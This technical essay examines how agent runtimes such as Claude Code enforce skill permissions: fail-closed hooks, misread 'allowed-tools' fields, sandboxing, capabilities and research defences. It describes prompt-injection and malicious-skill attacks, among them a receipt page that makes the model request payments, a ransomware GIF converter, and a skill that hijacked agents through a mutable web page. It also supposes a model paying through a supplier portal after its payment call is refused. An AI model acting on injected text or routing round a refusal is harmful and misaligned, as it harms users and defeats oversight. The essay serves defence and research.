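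A hook can also crash after printing its answer. If the output is valid and the hook then exits with code 1, Claude Code ignores the exit code and follows the output. A script that prints its approval before finishing its checks could therefore crash and still approve the call. With `onFailure` set to `block`, such a run counts as a failure.

A dispatcher can avoid these cases by starting from a refusal:

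```
decision = REFUSE
try within 2 seconds:
    if every check returns PERMIT:
        decision = PERMIT
on timeout or any error:
    decision = REFUSE
```

Only one line of code can permit the call, and it runs only after every check has finished. An answer that arrives after the time limit has no effect. A missing decision must not count as approval either. In Anthropic's system, for example, if a hook finishes normally without a decision, the call still goes through the usual permission rules.

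Since a hook can't override a deny rule, an administrator who has disabled `pay-invoice` should write a deny rule instead of relying on a script that looks for the skill's name.

### The cost in availability

Failing closed can stop people from working. Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* describes how administrators can choose what happens when Claude Code can't fetch the organisation's policy at start-up. By default, Claude Code continues with the copy from the last successful fetch, or without that policy on a machine that has never received it. Administrators can instead require a fresh copy, in which case Claude Code exits if it can't get one.

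Anthropic warns that, with this option on, nobody can start Claude Code while the settings server is unreachable. The login commands are exempt because an expired login may have caused the fetch to fail, and the user would need to log in again to fix it. For sessions that also reach the model through Anthropic's servers, the option probably adds little downtime, since an outage there would often stop the agent anyway.

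The default is harder to justify on a new machine than on one with a saved policy. A saved copy may be a day out of date but still contains yesterday's restrictions. For the expenses agent, a sensible compromise would be to use a saved copy for perhaps a few hours, then refuse to run skills until the runtime can fetch a new one.

If a managed setting has one restrictive value and Claude Code can't read what the administrator wrote, it generally uses the restrictive value, but some settings have no safe value to fall back on. Anthropic makes an exception for `disableAllHooks`, because switching off every hook would also switch off the organisation's own security checks. It also lets an unreadable minimum or maximum version fail open. Claude Code likewise drops an unreadable value for the setting that stops sessions when the sandbox is unavailable, so that one typo can't stop work across a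 whole company.

Other exceptions look more doubtful. If the operating system denies Claude Code permission to read a managed settings file, and no other administrator's source supplies a policy, every session starts without the file's restrictions. The failure appears in the diagnostic commands. An administrator who sets the wrong file permissions while trying to protect the policy could thus switch it off. For other read failures, such as a disk error, Claude Code exits.

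Failing closed also gives an attacker a way to block legitimate work. Suppose the runtime ends the session after three refused calls. An attacker could then stop the employee's expense claim by putting a sentence on a receipt page that gets the model to request `pay-invoice` three times. Failing open would be worse, because anyone who could make the check fail could get the payment through. The runtime should refuse only the call itself and let the rest of the task continue, with a general limit on repeated calls to keep the model from looping.

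### When partial operation is acceptable

A runtime can safely skip a broken part and continue if the part's absence only reduces what the agent can do. For example, if the manifest for `export-table` doesn't parse, the agent can still read receipts. Claude Code does this with the MCP servers that an organisation supplies, dropping any server whose definition fails validation and loading the others.

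Restrictions need more care because they often limit a permission written beside them. For example, an administrator might allow a whole folder but deny one subfolder. If Claude Code can't read the managed deny list at all, it also withholds the allow rules, so the folder doesn't become available without its exception. If a single deny rule is malformed, Claude Code skips that rule with a warning and applies the rest. The sandbox settings are stricter, and one invalid entry in a list of denied websites makes Claude Code withhold the managed list of allowed ones. This is safer than skipping the entry, which may have been a needed exception to the allowed list.

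These protections are recent. Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value in the managed sandbox settings could make Claude Code drop all of those settings except the ones for credentials. An administrator who mistyped the name of one website could have lost the file restrictions too.

The agent also has to say when a result is partial. If `read-page` fails on one of 25 receipts, the agent can total the other 24, but it must tell the employee that one is missing. Otherwise the total is wrong but looks complete.

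### What to tell the model after a refusal

A model that receives an error often tries something else. This helps when it corrects a misspelt name, but the model may also respond to the refusal of `pay-invoice` by paying through the supplier portal. The error message can't prevent this, so the runtime must check the other route too. The message can still make the attempt less likely and keep the model from retrying calls that will never work.

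Claude Code uses both arrangements for skills whose instructions contain a shell command that must run before the model sees the instructions. In most modes, if the permission check returns anything other than "allow", Claude Code aborts the skill and the model never receives its instructions. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions, a command that would otherwise need the user's approval usually doesn't abort the skill. The model receives the instructions and is told to run the command itself, which is acceptable because its request goes through the usual checks.

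For the expenses agent, useful messages might be:

| Event | Message to the model |
| --- | --- |
| `export-table` is inactive | `export-table` did not run because it isn't loaded. Load it first. |
| `pay-invoice` is disabled | This skill did not run and isn't available for this task. Don't do the same thing another way. Tell the user. |
| An argument is invalid | `export-table` did not run. `overwrite` must be true or false. |
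| The policy service timed out | `export-table` did not run because a permission check timed out. Retry once, then tell the user. |
| The script stopped midway | `export-table` started but did not finish. The file may be incomplete. Check it before retrying. |

Each message makes clear whether anything ran and whether a retry could help. If a script stops midway and the message wrongly reports a refusal, the model could repeat an action that had already taken effect. Unlisted and disabled skills can share a message because the model can't do anything about either, but the log should record which it was for the administrator.

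The runtime should build these messages from fixed text and names in its own registry. Including the model's arguments or the script's error output might repeat instructions from an untrusted web page and give the model another chance to follow them.

When a user rejects an action in Claude Code and adds a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues. If the user rejects an action in the main conversation without a comment, Claude Code stops the turn, so the model isn't left to guess what the user objected to. People need an explanation too, but when a new policy blocks an MCP server that someone has already set up, the server disappears from the list without a warning. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to tell the affected users.

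## The gap between documented and enforced permissions

A runtime that fails closed can still run something its administrator thinks it blocks. Administrators rarely read a runtime's source code. They learn what it permits from documentation, tutorials and the skills' manifests, any of which may describe a check that the code doesn't contain. An administrator who believes one line in a manifest confines `export-table` to a single tool has no reason to write the deny rule needed to confine it.

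The gap is the difference between what a careful reader would expect the runtime to carry out and what it does carry out. It takes four forms:

| Form | What the reader believes | What the runtime does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misread grant | A line limits the skill to certain tools | Lets those tools run without a prompt |
| Unenforced restriction | The runtime blocks a call | Has no check for that call |
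| Partial restriction | A rule applies everywhere | Applies it only in some modes, folders or sessions |
| Undocumented power | The listed tools are all the skill can use | Also runs other tools or scripts |

### A permission that looks like a restriction

The manifest field `allowed-tools` is the clearest example of a permission grant that can be misread as a restriction. The Agent Skills specification describes it as an experimental list of pre-approved tools and warns that support may vary between agents, but the name could just as easily mean that only those tools are allowed.

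The two readings give different results. Suppose the runtime's rules already sort tools into those that run freely, those that need a prompt because no rule covers them, and those it refuses. A manifest then lists some tools:

```
As a pre-approval:
  runs freely = free ∪ (prompt ∩ listed)
  prompts     = prompt \ listed
  refused     = refused, as before

As a restriction:
  runs freely = free ∩ listed
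  prompts     = prompt ∩ listed
  refused     = everything else
```

In the expenses example, suppose `read-page` runs without a prompt, while `export-table` and a tool called `send-mail` need one. The administrator has disabled `pay-invoice`. The manifest contains the line `allowed-tools: export-table`.

| Tool | Without the line | Line as a pre-approval | Line as a restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
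| `read-page` | Runs | Runs | Refused |
| `export-table` | Prompts | Runs | Prompts |
| `send-mail` | Prompts | Prompts | Refused |
| `pay-invoice` | Refused | Refused | Refused |

If the line works as a pre-approval, its only effect is to remove the prompt for `export-table`, so an author who added it to make the skill safer has made it slightly less safe.

Claude Code treats the field as a pre-approval. Anthropic states that every tool remains callable and that the user's permission settings still govern unlisted tools. Deny rules and explicit ask rules override the field, so a manifest can't re-enable a tool the user has denied.

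Some tutorials teach the opposite. Claude Ninja's *Allowed Tools* calls the field a safety boundary, says the agent can't use any tool missing from the list, and shows a sample session in which the runtime blocks the `Write` tool. Its example deployment skill lists every `git` and `docker compose` command. In Claude Code, that list would remove the prompts for those commands and block nothing, so a cautious author who followed the tutorial would get less supervision than one who left the field out. SkillShield (2026), a guide published with a skill scanner, similarly says that a skill with only `git` can't directly execute arbitrary code.

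Security researchers Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*. They describe an author who restricts a skill with this field, and they count Claude Code among the runtimes that honour the restriction. They also report that Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, doesn't read the field. They worry that a restriction might work where someone reviews the skill but not where someone deploys it. But the field grants permissions in Claude Code, so an application that ignores it gives the skill fewer permissions, which is inconvenient but safe.

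Their worry does apply to a skill moved to Claude Code from IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, where the same line is a restriction.

Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agent Skills*, compared how several other hosts treat such declarations. Together with the vendors' documentation, their results give at least four meanings for one line:

| Host | Effect on a listed tool | Effect on other tools |
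| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Runs without a prompt until the user's next message | None |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Runs without a prompt | None documented |
| IBM watsonx Orchestrate | Stays available | The agent can't call them, with some exceptions |
| Deep Agents | None, though the model sees the line | None |
| OpenAI Codex and Microsoft Agent Framework | None documented | None documented |

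An administrator therefore needs to know the host as well as the contents of the manifest to work out what a skill may do.

### How much a manifest can grant

In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field in a skill grants permissions, so it matters who can write one. An allow rule in a project's shared settings file takes effect only after the user trusts the folder, but Claude Code applies `allowed-tools` in a project's skill even in a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted. Someone who can't get a permission accepted through the settings file can therefore put it in a skill, and it will take effect when the user or the model invokes that skill.

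Anthropic warns users to review this field in any repository before they run Claude Code there. This advice suits a programmer who opens a few repositories a week, but a browser agent may download a folder and start work in it within seconds. Since version 2.1.282, an organisation can set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore the field in project and personal skills. The tools are then subject to the organisation's own rules and the usual prompts. For the expenses agent, this setting would be the better default.

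A skill can also pre-approve more commands than it needs. Anthropic's documentation contains two example skills that each run one bundled script. The chart-drawing example pre-approves only that script, identified by its full path in the skill's folder. The other example, which draws a map of a codebase, pre-approves every command that starts with `python3`. Both skills work without permission prompts, but for the rest of that turn the second also pre-approves any other Python program the model decides to run. The chart-drawing example is therefore the safer one to copy.

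Xia and colleagues describe a similar example from Copilot CLI's documentation, in which a skill contains an image conversion script and can pre-approve `shell`, which covers all shell commands. The user sees an image converter, but accepting its declaration means trusting much more than the conversion script.

### Removing a tool from a skill

Claude Code's `disallowed-tools` field removes the listed tools from the set available to the model while the skill is active. The one exception is a tool for ending the conversation, which the field can't remove while any other tool remains. If the manifest for `export-table` contained `disallowed-tools: send-mail`, the model couldn't send mail during that turn, whereas leaving `send-mail` out of `allowed-tools` wouldn't stop it from doing so.

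The restriction ends with the user's next message and, like any denylist, doesn't block tools that nobody thought to list. An author can't combine the two fields to allow only certain tools, because one removes prompts and the other removes named tools.

Claude Code offers a closer match through two other fields. With `context: fork`, a skill runs in a separate subagent, and the `agent` field sets the subagent's type, which determines its tools and permissions. A developer could define a subagent that has only `read-page` and run the skill there. The tool list is then part of the subagent's definition instead of the skill, so an administrator can keep it where the skill's author can't edit it.

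None of these three fields is in the open standard, so a skill that depends on them for safety is safe only in Claude Code.

### Declarations without a check

To find out whether a restriction is enforced, someone has to attempt the call it should block. Xia and colleagues did this with Deep Agents, LangChain's open-source agent framework. They gave the agent a skill whose helper script could add three numbers for a report and also overwrite a protected file. They replaced the model with a scripted stand-in that always proposed the same actions, so any difference in the outcome came from the framework.

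The Deep Agents configuration had a rule against writing to the protected folder. The rule blocked the framework's file-editing tool, but the shell tool still changed the file. According to the Deep Agents documentation, the rule covers only the built-in file tools. An administrator who read the rule but not that note would have expected it to protect the file.

Requiring approval for every shell call added the missing check on the shell. The file stayed unchanged when the researchers rejected the call that would have modified it. When they approved the report command, the script returned the correct total of 6 without changing the file.

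They then ran the same actions with a manifest that declared `allowed-tools: execute` (the shell tool), one that declared `allowed-tools: read_file`, and one with no `allowed-tools` field. The framework enforced the same permissions each time. With the approval requirement off, the shell changed the file even when the manifest listed only `read_file`. With it on, listing `execute` did not remove the approval prompt. The framework copies the field into the model's prompt but doesn't use it to enforce permissions.

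A cooperative model may still keep to the list of skills declared in its prompt. This makes the missing check harder to find, because in ordinary use the framework would appear to be enforcing the list.

### Rules that apply only in some places

A rule can work where its author tests it and have no effect elsewhere. In July 2026, Cursor user ofir-drift reported an apparent example in *disable-model-invocation*. The field of that name reportedly hid skills from the model when they were in Cursor's own folders, but not when they were in the shared `.agents/skills/` folder.

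The report probably doesn't describe a real flaw. Another person on the forum tried an example skill in the shared folder, and the field worked. The user then couldn't reproduce the problem in an empty project. In the original project, the model still named the skill when asked for a full list. According to its response to a follow-up question, the name came from a list of changed files at the start of the conversation, and the skill wasn't in the official list of available skills.

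The model had mixed text from two places, so its answer was poor evidence about the runtime. Checking a restriction by asking the model "which skills do you have?" can produce the same false alarm, or false reassurance if the model omits a skill. The dispatcher's records are a better source.

The forum discussion raised a plausible way for such a restriction to fail. If two folders contain copies of the same skill and only one copy has the field, a runtime that removes duplicates might keep the copy without it. A runtime that finds this conflict should apply the stricter of the two manifests or refuse to load either copy.

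Permission modes create a better-documented partial restriction. Anthropic explains that the `allowed_tools` option in its Agent SDK controls approval, not availability. If the list contains `Read` and `Grep`, those two tools run automatically, but the other tools remain available, and the permission mode determines whether they can run. Anthropic says that in `bypassPermissions` mode, the SDK approves every call that reaches the mode check. A developer who combined that mode with a list of only `Read` and `Grep` would have an agent that could also run shell commands without asking for approval.

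Deny rules avoid this problem because the SDK checks them before the permission mode. A developer who must use `bypassPermissions` should put forbidden tools in `disallowed_tools`, which blocks them in every mode.

GitHub's gh-aw runs coding agents in automated workflows. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) reports that in April, gh-aw workflows using Claude switched from `bypassPermissions` to the narrower `acceptEdits`. The same change added MCP servers that were missing from the list of allowed tools. GitHub's stated reason was that the old flag was deprecated. The missing entries had probably caused little trouble before, since the old mode would have approved those tools anyway. If so, the list had appeared to restrict the agents but had almost no effect.

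In Claude Code, whether a setting disables a skill can also depend on which file it is in. An organisation can disable the bundled `code-review` skill by setting its alias, `review`, to `off` in managed settings. The same line in a user's personal settings file leaves the skill on, because Claude Code compares entries in that file only with skill names. Before version 2.1.260, an entry under an alias didn't work in either file.

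Skills can also contain shell commands that Claude Code runs before the model receives the instructions. If a skill was downloaded from the user's online account, Claude Code runs these commands in a cloud session, where an isolated container limits the damage, but not in an ordinary session on the user's machine. This difference is sensible, but it could mislead a reviewer who tries the skill on a laptop, sees no command run, and approves it for scheduled work in the cloud.

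Settings with similar names can have different effects. In a Claude Code settings file, `permissions.additionalDirectories` only gives the agent access to the files in another folder. In the TypeScript version of the Agent SDK, the `additionalDirectories` option also loads the skills in that folder. A developer who wanted the agent to read old receipts could register new skills by accident.

### Powers missing from the list

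A skill's tool list can be accurate and still leave out some of what the skill can do. In IBM's inventory example, the skill lists only a tool that looks up stock levels, but the agent also runs two Python scripts in the skill's folder, which calculate how long the stock will last and how much to reorder. According to IBM, the agent can also call `get_customer_profile`, a tool the developer gave to the agent as a whole.

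In IBM's example, the configuration gives the agent as a whole four tools, including two for placing and updating orders. During an inventory check, the agent can't call the order tools but can look up a customer. One rule that fits the example is that a tool becomes restricted once some skill lists it, and otherwise stays available to every skill. Under that rule, if an administrator gave the agent a payment tool that no skill listed, every skill could use it. IBM's overview page would lead the administrator to expect the opposite, because it says the agent can call only the listed tools. Anyone who depends on this restriction should test it by having the agent try to call an unlisted tool.

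A skill's name can also affect when it runs. If a project contains a skill named `verify` or `simplify`, Claude Code tells the model to run it before each commit, even if the skill's manifest doesn't request this. Changes to documentation and tests are exempt. Anthropic documents the behaviour, but a reviewer who reads only the skill's folder would not learn about it.

### What the user approved and what runs later

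Li and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what a person approves when installing a skill and what the skill can later cause the agent to do. The person sees a description and perhaps reads SKILL.md. The skill's instructions can then direct the agent to use any file, login or network connection available to it.

The difference is larger because the approval lasts for all later sessions, covers every kind of action, and, like Claude Code's skill rules, applies to the skill's name rather than to a particular version of its files.

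In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated the problem with a skill that appeared to convert images to GIFs. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning normal output to the agent. Nothing checked whether the access the script received matched the purpose the user had approved. A converter needs to read some images and write others, so a permission limited to those files, with no network access, would have stopped the download.

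Li and colleagues somewhat overstate how much a single approval covers, at least for hosts like Claude Code, where installing a skill does not turn off prompts for unlisted tools. The user may therefore get another chance to refuse. But a prompt to run a script shows the command, not everything the program will do. If the employee approves one run of `export-table`, that approval covers everything the script does unless a sandbox limits it.

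The fingerprint described earlier would detect a later edit to the skill's script, but not a change to something outside the skill's folder. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security distributed a skill whose files contained nothing harmful but directed the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled. They changed the page after the skill had passed review, and more than 26,000 agents came under their control. The skill's files still matched the approved version. The same group surveyed 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 referred to outside instructions that someone else could change.

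The missing safeguard was a fixed copy of those instructions. A runtime could require skills to include the documents they rely on, so the fingerprint covers them. If a skill has to read a live page, the runtime should treat the page's text like any other web content and give it no extra authority just because an approved skill fetched it.

Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't delete installed copies or add the skill to anyone's list of disabled skills, so an administrator who hears of a removal still has to disable the skill locally. When hosting platforms removed a malicious skill in 2026, they acted within twelve hours of hearing about it, but the copies on users' machines remained.

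Li and colleagues propose tying approval to one version of a skill and asking again when the skill changes. Because this would interrupt people at every update, they suggest asking only when the change is large enough. Size seems like a poor test, since deleting the line `disable-model-invocation: true` removes a restriction, while rewriting a page of help text may change nothing important. It would be better to ask whenever an update changes a script, a permission field or an outside address. Changes to the instructions are harder to judge, because one sentence can redirect the agent.

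They also suggest separate permissions for different kinds of action, as on Android phones. They warn that too many prompts led early Android users to approve requests without reading them. Anthropic measured the same fatigue in Claude Code.

Even within a single approval step, what a person sees can differ from what their approval does. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, can propose changes to its own skills and hold them until a person approves. Xia and colleagues found that the preview of a proposed change failed when the proposal replaced a whole file. The preview code treated the proposal as a search-and-replace edit with no search text, while the approval code treated it as a complete replacement. The approver saw the same failed preview for valid and malformed proposals, but approving a valid one changed the skill.

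A separate validation step blocked the malformed proposal, but nothing ensured that the preview matched the change it was supposed to show. A runtime can ensure this by preparing the new file once, showing it to the approver, and installing that exact file.

### A skill's needs as one input to policy

Xia and colleagues propose separating what a skill requests from the decision about what it gets. They reviewed 36 agent systems and 51 academic papers and combined the common practices into a reference architecture, a general plan that developers can adapt. Its four layers cover the supply of skills, their use in a task, control over their actions, and the records that follow.

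In the control layer, one part of the host decides whether to permit an action and another enforces the decision. The deciding part considers the rules for the organisation, user, agent and resource, as well as anything the skill has declared, and sets how long a skill's grant lasts. The enforcing part must detect every action that could reach the resource, including shell commands that run while the runtime is still preparing a skill's instructions.

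For the expenses agent, the steps would be:

1. `export-table` declares that it needs to read receipts and write a spreadsheet.
2. The runtime looks up the administrator's rules, which permit reading and require approval for writing.
3. The model requests a write, and the runtime asks the employee.
4. The dispatcher carries out the decision and records which rule produced it.

If `export-table` declared that it needed to send mail, the administrator could review the declaration, but it wouldn't permit the skill to send any. If `coupon-finder` declared that it needed nothing, it would still be unlisted. As long as the policy treats declarations as requests, a false one wouldn't give a skill any extra access. An honest declaration is still useful because it shows conflicts between a skill and a policy before a task fails halfway.

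Of eight systems that Xia and colleagues assessed in October 2026, only Claude Code, Copilot CLI and Aeon recognised permission declarations in skills. Hermes Agent used declarations to pass chosen environment variables into a sandbox, and OpenClaw could approve programs that a skill referred to. The other three had permission controls that took no documented input from the skill.

Across the eight systems, the researchers found documented support for the six functions that cover supply, use and control in 47 of 48 cases, though some of it applied only under particular settings. These ratings come largely from vendors' documentation, which may differ from the code. The researchers tested only two frameworks, Deep Agents and Hermes Agent, and each had at least one result that fell short of the researchers' requirements. They chose these two partly because each had a known engineering concern,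 so the results don't show how common such problems are. The results do suggest that high documentation ratings should give an administrator little reassurance.

ChatGPT Plugins, an older system that OpenAI closed in April 2024, came closer to enforcing exactly what was declared. It gave the model a manifest of operations with typed arguments. The model could request only those operations, and the plugin's code ran on its provider's server. Li and colleagues treat this as the standard that skills have fallen below. Plugins were less flexible, though, because developers had to write a formal description of a web service and couldn't easily describe a procedure with many steps. Skills became popular partly because anyone can write one in ordinary prose, which a runtime can't enforce.

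### Making documentation match the code

Documentation drifts from the code when people maintain the two separately. A developer can instead keep one table of manifest fields that the runtime uses for enforcement and that a program also uses to produce the reference page:

| Field | Kind | Code that applies it | If the runtime can't apply it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `description` | Information | Skill list | Ignore it |
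| `allowed-tools` | Grant | Approval check | Ignore it and warn |
| `disallowed-tools` | Restriction | Dispatcher | Refuse to load the skill |

If a developer removes the code for `disallowed-tools`, the build should fail or the field should disappear from the reference page. Documentation generated from the code can still describe a bad rule, but a reviewer who reads "applies in untrusted folders" on the page can object to it. Conformance tests are needed to check whether the code behaves as the table describes.

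A runtime can safely ignore a grant but not a restriction. `allowed-tools` is a grant in Claude Code and a restriction in IBM's product, so a runtime can't determine which one the author meant. The standard would be clearer with two fields, one listing the tools that need no prompt and the other listing the only tools available. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the standard, could define both, but its members would still have to implement them.

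Copilot CLI has separate command-line options for limiting tools and for pre-approving them. According to GitHub's *allowing tools*, `--available-tools` sets which tools exist for the session, `--allow-tool` removes prompts, and `--deny-tool` blocks a tool or command. One example makes shell and file tools available, pre-approves `git` commands and denies `git push`. A reader can tell which option limits the agent without knowing the history of a field name.

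gh-aw shows how a system can refuse what it can't provide. Its users declare tools in a workflow file, which a compiler checks before anything runs. According to GitHub, the compiler rejects a `web-search` declaration for Copilot, whose built-in web tools are off in that setting. For two other agents, Gemini and Pi, the declaration has no effect and the compiler prints a warning. A warning is enough there, because the workflow merely lacks a search tool. A restriction that had no effect would deserve a rejection.

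According to the same page, declaring either `web-search` or `web-fetch` with Codex turns on one shared tool that does both. Someone who reviews a workflow file and sees only `web-fetch` would underestimate what the agent can do, so a compiler should probably make this more visible.

Showing the permissions actually in effect would help with that. Claude Code's `/status` command does part of this job by listing each skill whose `allowed-tools` field it has ignored so far in the session because of the organisation's rules. For the expenses agent, a fuller display might look like this:

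```
Skill: export-table, version 2, active

read-page       runs            administrator's rule
export-table    asks first      writes a file
send-mail       asks first      no rule, default applies
pay-invoice     refused         disabled by administrator
coupon-finder   refused         not on the allowlist

Ignored: allowed-tools (manifest grants are off)
```

The runtime should produce each line by running a trial request through the dispatcher's own checks and stopping before execution. If separate code worked out the answers, the display could stop matching the dispatcher's behavior, as a manual can. The reason on each line shows the administrator which setting to change.

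An accurate display may still not show which files the agent can change. If the agent had a general command line, the entry "shell: asks first" would be true, but the employee would learn almost nothing from it about which files a command might change. Similarly, "writes a file" describes what the author of `export-table` intended, but the script can write any file that the operating system lets it open.

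## Confining a skill's scripts to what they were granted

Once the dispatcher lets `export-table` start, the script runs under the employee's account and can open any file the employee can. The dispatcher's check doesn't limit what the script does after that, and it doesn't apply when something else starts a script. For example, a general shell tool could run the disabled `pay-invoice` skill's script because the file is still on the disk.

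The runtime therefore has to limit the process that runs the script, as well as the request that starts it.

### Five steps around each run

The runtime exposes only the files of active skills, gives each skill its own sandbox, passes in specific files instead of the employee's full access, checks that the code hasn't changed, and takes everything back when the skill stops:

```
run_script(skill, inputs, output):
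    if skill not in runnable(agent):
        return refuse("skill not available")

    copy = private, read-only copy of the skill's files
    if hash(copy) != approved_hash[skill]:
        return refuse("skill changed since approval")

    box = new sandbox(files = [copy, interpreter], network = none)
    give box a read handle for each file in inputs
    give box a write handle for output

    run the script in box, with a time limit
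    on finish, timeout or deactivation:
        stop every process in box
        close its handles and delete box
```

On Linux, the runtime can give a process its own view of the disk, containing only the folders the runtime has added. If it hasn't added `pay-invoice`, a shell command that tries to open the script in that folder fails with "no such file", however the model wrote the command. If the agent needs a general shell tool, the runtime can sandbox that too and add a skill's folder only while the skill is active.

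Hiding the files isn't enough. While `export-table` is active, the agent could copy its script into a working folder, and the copy would remain after deactivation unless the runtime deleted that folder too. Marking the folder as non-executable doesn't help, because `python3` only has to read a script to run it. A model that has read the script can also write it out again. Hiding files is therefore a better defence against a confused model than a manipulated one. Against a manipulated model, it matters more that no code in the sandbox, whoever wrote it, can reach the supplier portal login.

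The runtime hashes the copy it is about to run, because another program could change the original between the check and the run. When a skill is deactivated, the runtime stops every process in the sandbox, including any the script left running in the background. Login credentials are harder to take back, since a script can copy them, so the runtime should keep them outside the sandbox or issue tokens that expire within minutes.

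### The confused deputy

The handles in the pseudocode come from older work on capabilities. Norm Hardy explained the problem they solve in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write in its own system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

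The compiler, which was the deputy, had permission to write in the system folder, but the user who ran it did not. The user supplied only a file name, and when the compiler tried to open that file, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions. Nothing in the compiler's request to open the file showed that it was acting for the user.

A capability is a reference that identifies a thing and carries the authority to use it, like an open file handle. If users had to pass the compiler a handle for the debugging file, this user couldn't have passed one for the billing file, because the user had no access to it. In an object-capability system, a program starts with a few references and can get more only by creating objects or receiving references from programs it can already communicate with. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argued for this approach in 2003 because it removes ambient authority,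 so a program can't use anything it hasn't been given.

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) reports a confused deputy in two skills for Hermes Agent. One skill reads web feeds. The other takes a server's address as an argument and tests the connection using a stored login token. Nothing checked that the address belonged to the server the token was for, so text in a feed could influence where the agent sent the token. In sandboxed tests, a fake token reached the wrong server in 5 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 6 of 12 with GLM-5. The researchers' tool recommended a patch to the skill's code. A handle would avoid the problem because the skill would receive a connection to one server, with the token already attached and out of the skill's reach.

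For `export-table`, the runtime opens the receipts and creates the spreadsheet, then passes the script handles to those files. The runtime would become the confused deputy if it opened any path the model named, so it should accept only files that belong to the task and create the output in a reserved folder. For anything else, it can show the employee a file picker, so that choosing a file also grants access to it.

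An owner can make a capability revocable by handing out a forwarder, which passes requests on to the real object until the owner turns it off. Miller and colleagues gave this answer to critics who objected that capabilities could not be taken back. Linux has no general way to withdraw an open file from a running process, so to take back a script's access, the runtime has to end the process or put a forwarder between the script and the file.

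### Predicting what a script will do

Someone still has to decide which handles and permissions a script needs. One way to find out is to read its code, which two research systems do in different ways.

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from Brown University that uses program analysis, without a model, to follow every path through a tool's source code and list its effects, such as writing files or sending data over the network. The prototype covers MCP tool servers, not skills, but the method could apply to a skill's scripts.

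The analysis can show that a tool writes files, but often not which ones, because the path arrives only when the model calls the tool. The developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox that receives new limits with every call. A second analysis checks that every effect has a sandbox and that no code alters the limits before they reach it. Before each call, the client compares the tool's effects with the user's policy and either refuses the call or sends limits for it.

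To test the prototype, the researchers recorded three sessions with a coding agent and replayed them under four kinds of protection. Each session had a version that did what the user wanted and a slightly altered version with an unwanted effect.

| Protection | Wanted versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
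| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with a sandbox for each effect | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The single sandbox blocked a change the user had requested to a shell start-up file. It also let a tool send undisclosed usage data and let the agent publish a project containing a secret key. Its rules were fixed, so they couldn't allow the agent to publish one project but not another.

The researchers tested only three scenarios and supplied a suitable policy for each call in advance. The test shows that small sandboxes can enforce a good policy, but not that anyone can write one for each call. The prototype also handles only Rust, whose strict rules make analysis easier. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms with Python and JavaScript. Developers also have to change their tools, and a tool on a remote server would need to prove that it is running the code that was analyzed.

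*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a model for the difficult part. It gives each skill a separate permission manifest. An entry might allow the skill to read files in the working folder, require confirmation before it deletes one, or deny web uploads. Before each tool call, fixed rules translate the requested tool into one of these permissions and look it up in the manifest.

This doesn't work for a shell command that starts a script, because the command may reveal nothing about what the script does. SkillGuard therefore has a second, read-only model examine the command and the scripts it refers to. The model lists the permissions they need, and fixed rules compare that list with the manifest. If the analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command. In one test, someone had added a "backup" step to a document-editing skill, and the backup script sent the document to an outside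 server. The manifest didn't allow web uploads, so SkillGuard stopped the script.

The researchers used 50 skills from SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs safe skills with altered versions. Some alterations blend into the skill's instructions and others are obvious. The researchers wrote the manifests from the safe versions and automatically approved every request a manifest declared.

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Blunt attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
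| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 93% → 93% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 98% → 78% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 71% → 71% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

SkillGuard roughly halved the attacks, but Codex could no longer complete a fifth of its legitimate tasks. Pan and colleagues call the protection a lower bound because real users would refuse some of the requests that the test approved. That seems optimistic, since Claude Code users rarely refuse permission prompts.

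The researchers also wrote the manifests themselves, in good faith. An attacker who publishes a skill would write its manifest too and could declare web uploads in it. The helper model also has to read the attacker's script, and the benchmark doesn't appear to include scripts designed to mislead the model.

### Narrowing the grant to the task

Some attacks got past SkillGuard because they used only permissions that the skill needed for its ordinary work. An altered email skill forwarded the whole inbox to an outside address, which takes the same permission as sending one message. A limit on recipients could have stopped this. An altered document skill replaced politically sensitive words in a file it was supposed to edit. No file permission could have stopped that attack, because the harm was in the words the skill wrote.

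The permission to send email was right for the skill but too broad for the user's task. SkillScope, which Wu and colleagues used to survey overreaching skills, can also rewrite such skills to fix this problem. To find excessive actions, it maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts, generates user requests that would lead to each suspicious action, and runs the skill with and without that action. The action counts as excessive if the request didn't authorise it or if the task still succeeds without it.

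SkillScope keeps the excess action, because another user may want it, but adds a condition to SKILL.md, such as sending a report to Telegram only when the user asks. If the action is in a script, SkillScope splits the code into separate scripts for different tasks.

In a test on 95 overreaching skills, excessive actions during tasks fell from 472 to 54. Thirteen skills still overreached. All 249 legitimate tasks still worked, compared with 144 when the researchers simply removed the excessive actions. The rewritten skills gave similar results in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Trae.

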